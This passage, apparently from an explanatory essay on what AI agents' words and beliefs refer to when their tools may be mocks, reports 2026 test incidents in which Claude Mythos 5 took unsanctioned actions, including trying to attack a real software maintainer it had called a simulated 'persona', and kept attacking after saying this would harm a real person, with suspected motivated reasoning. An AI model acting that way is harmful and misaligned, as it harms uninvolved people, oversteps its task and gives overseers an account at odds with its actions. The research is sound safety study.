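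Names of particular things need separate treatment. If Hill Farm is a real business, its name refers to that business in both cases. If the testers invented it, there is no business for the name to refer to. A phrase such as "that transaction" might refer only to an entry in the mock tool's records.

Training could complicate this answer. Suppose developers trained the agent on thousands of practice tasks with mock tools and rewarded it whenever the mock records showed a payment. On a theory that ties content to what training rewarded, some internal states that guide the agent's tool use might be about those records rather than money, in something like a slow switch. The meaning of "paid" would be harder to shift, because the agent writes the word to users who still mean real payments by it.

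Because the messages are identical, the agents can't tell which tool they have by thinking about what "paid" means. They would need a message that differed between the two cases, such as a reply from the supplier. Without one, even the agent with the real tool might not know that it had paid, because if half the tools it used were mocks, its belief would be true partly by luck.

An agent can also suspect that its tool is a mock. If it writes "No money has really moved", its words are still about money, which is why the sentence is true if the tool is a mock and false if the payment was real. So what an agent's words refer to doesn't determine what it thinks its situation is.

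### A real person described as simulated

Anthropic describes four incidents during security tests in 2026 in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet.

In a separate incident in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case the model tried to attack a software maintainer unconnected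 to the test. No harm resulted. The model had called the people it targeted "personas", as if the test's designers had made them up.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. A model on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from shortly before a key step in the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model then continued from the edited summary, while a simulator with no internet access generated the results of its actions. The researchers did 25 runs at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. In separate copies of the situation, they asked the model directly about the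 maintainer.

After roughly four clarifications about who was real, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section directly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people, and Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on the question's wording, and was clear in only three models when they were asked simply whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

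Mythos 5 had found the account of the maintainer, a real person, and its words seem to have been about that person throughout. When it called the maintainer simulated, it was wrong about them, just as someone who says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete is wrong about Peano. If the model had been talking about an imaginary character, it would not have been wrong about the maintainer.

It is much harder to say what the model believed. Its answers with all the clarifications suggest that it thought the maintainer was real, but its conduct would make more sense if it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after each step of the 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and found that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. New evidence doesn't explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed and judged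 that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of these runs, and supported a link in only one.

The model often gave poor reasons. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. In 12% it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although that was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reached whatever conclusion let it continue its task. They say their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they had little information about the model's training. Alternatively, the model may have had no single stable belief about the maintainer, and may have responded differently to a direct question than to a half-finished task.

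The replays were also mock settings, which makes it harder to say what counts as a correct answer. The maintainer's name still referred to the real person, but nothing the model did in a replay could affect them. So when the model answered that continuing would harm a real person, its answer was true of the situation in the summary but not of the replay. The t results were simulated in every replay, but the model considered that possibility in only 9% of them.
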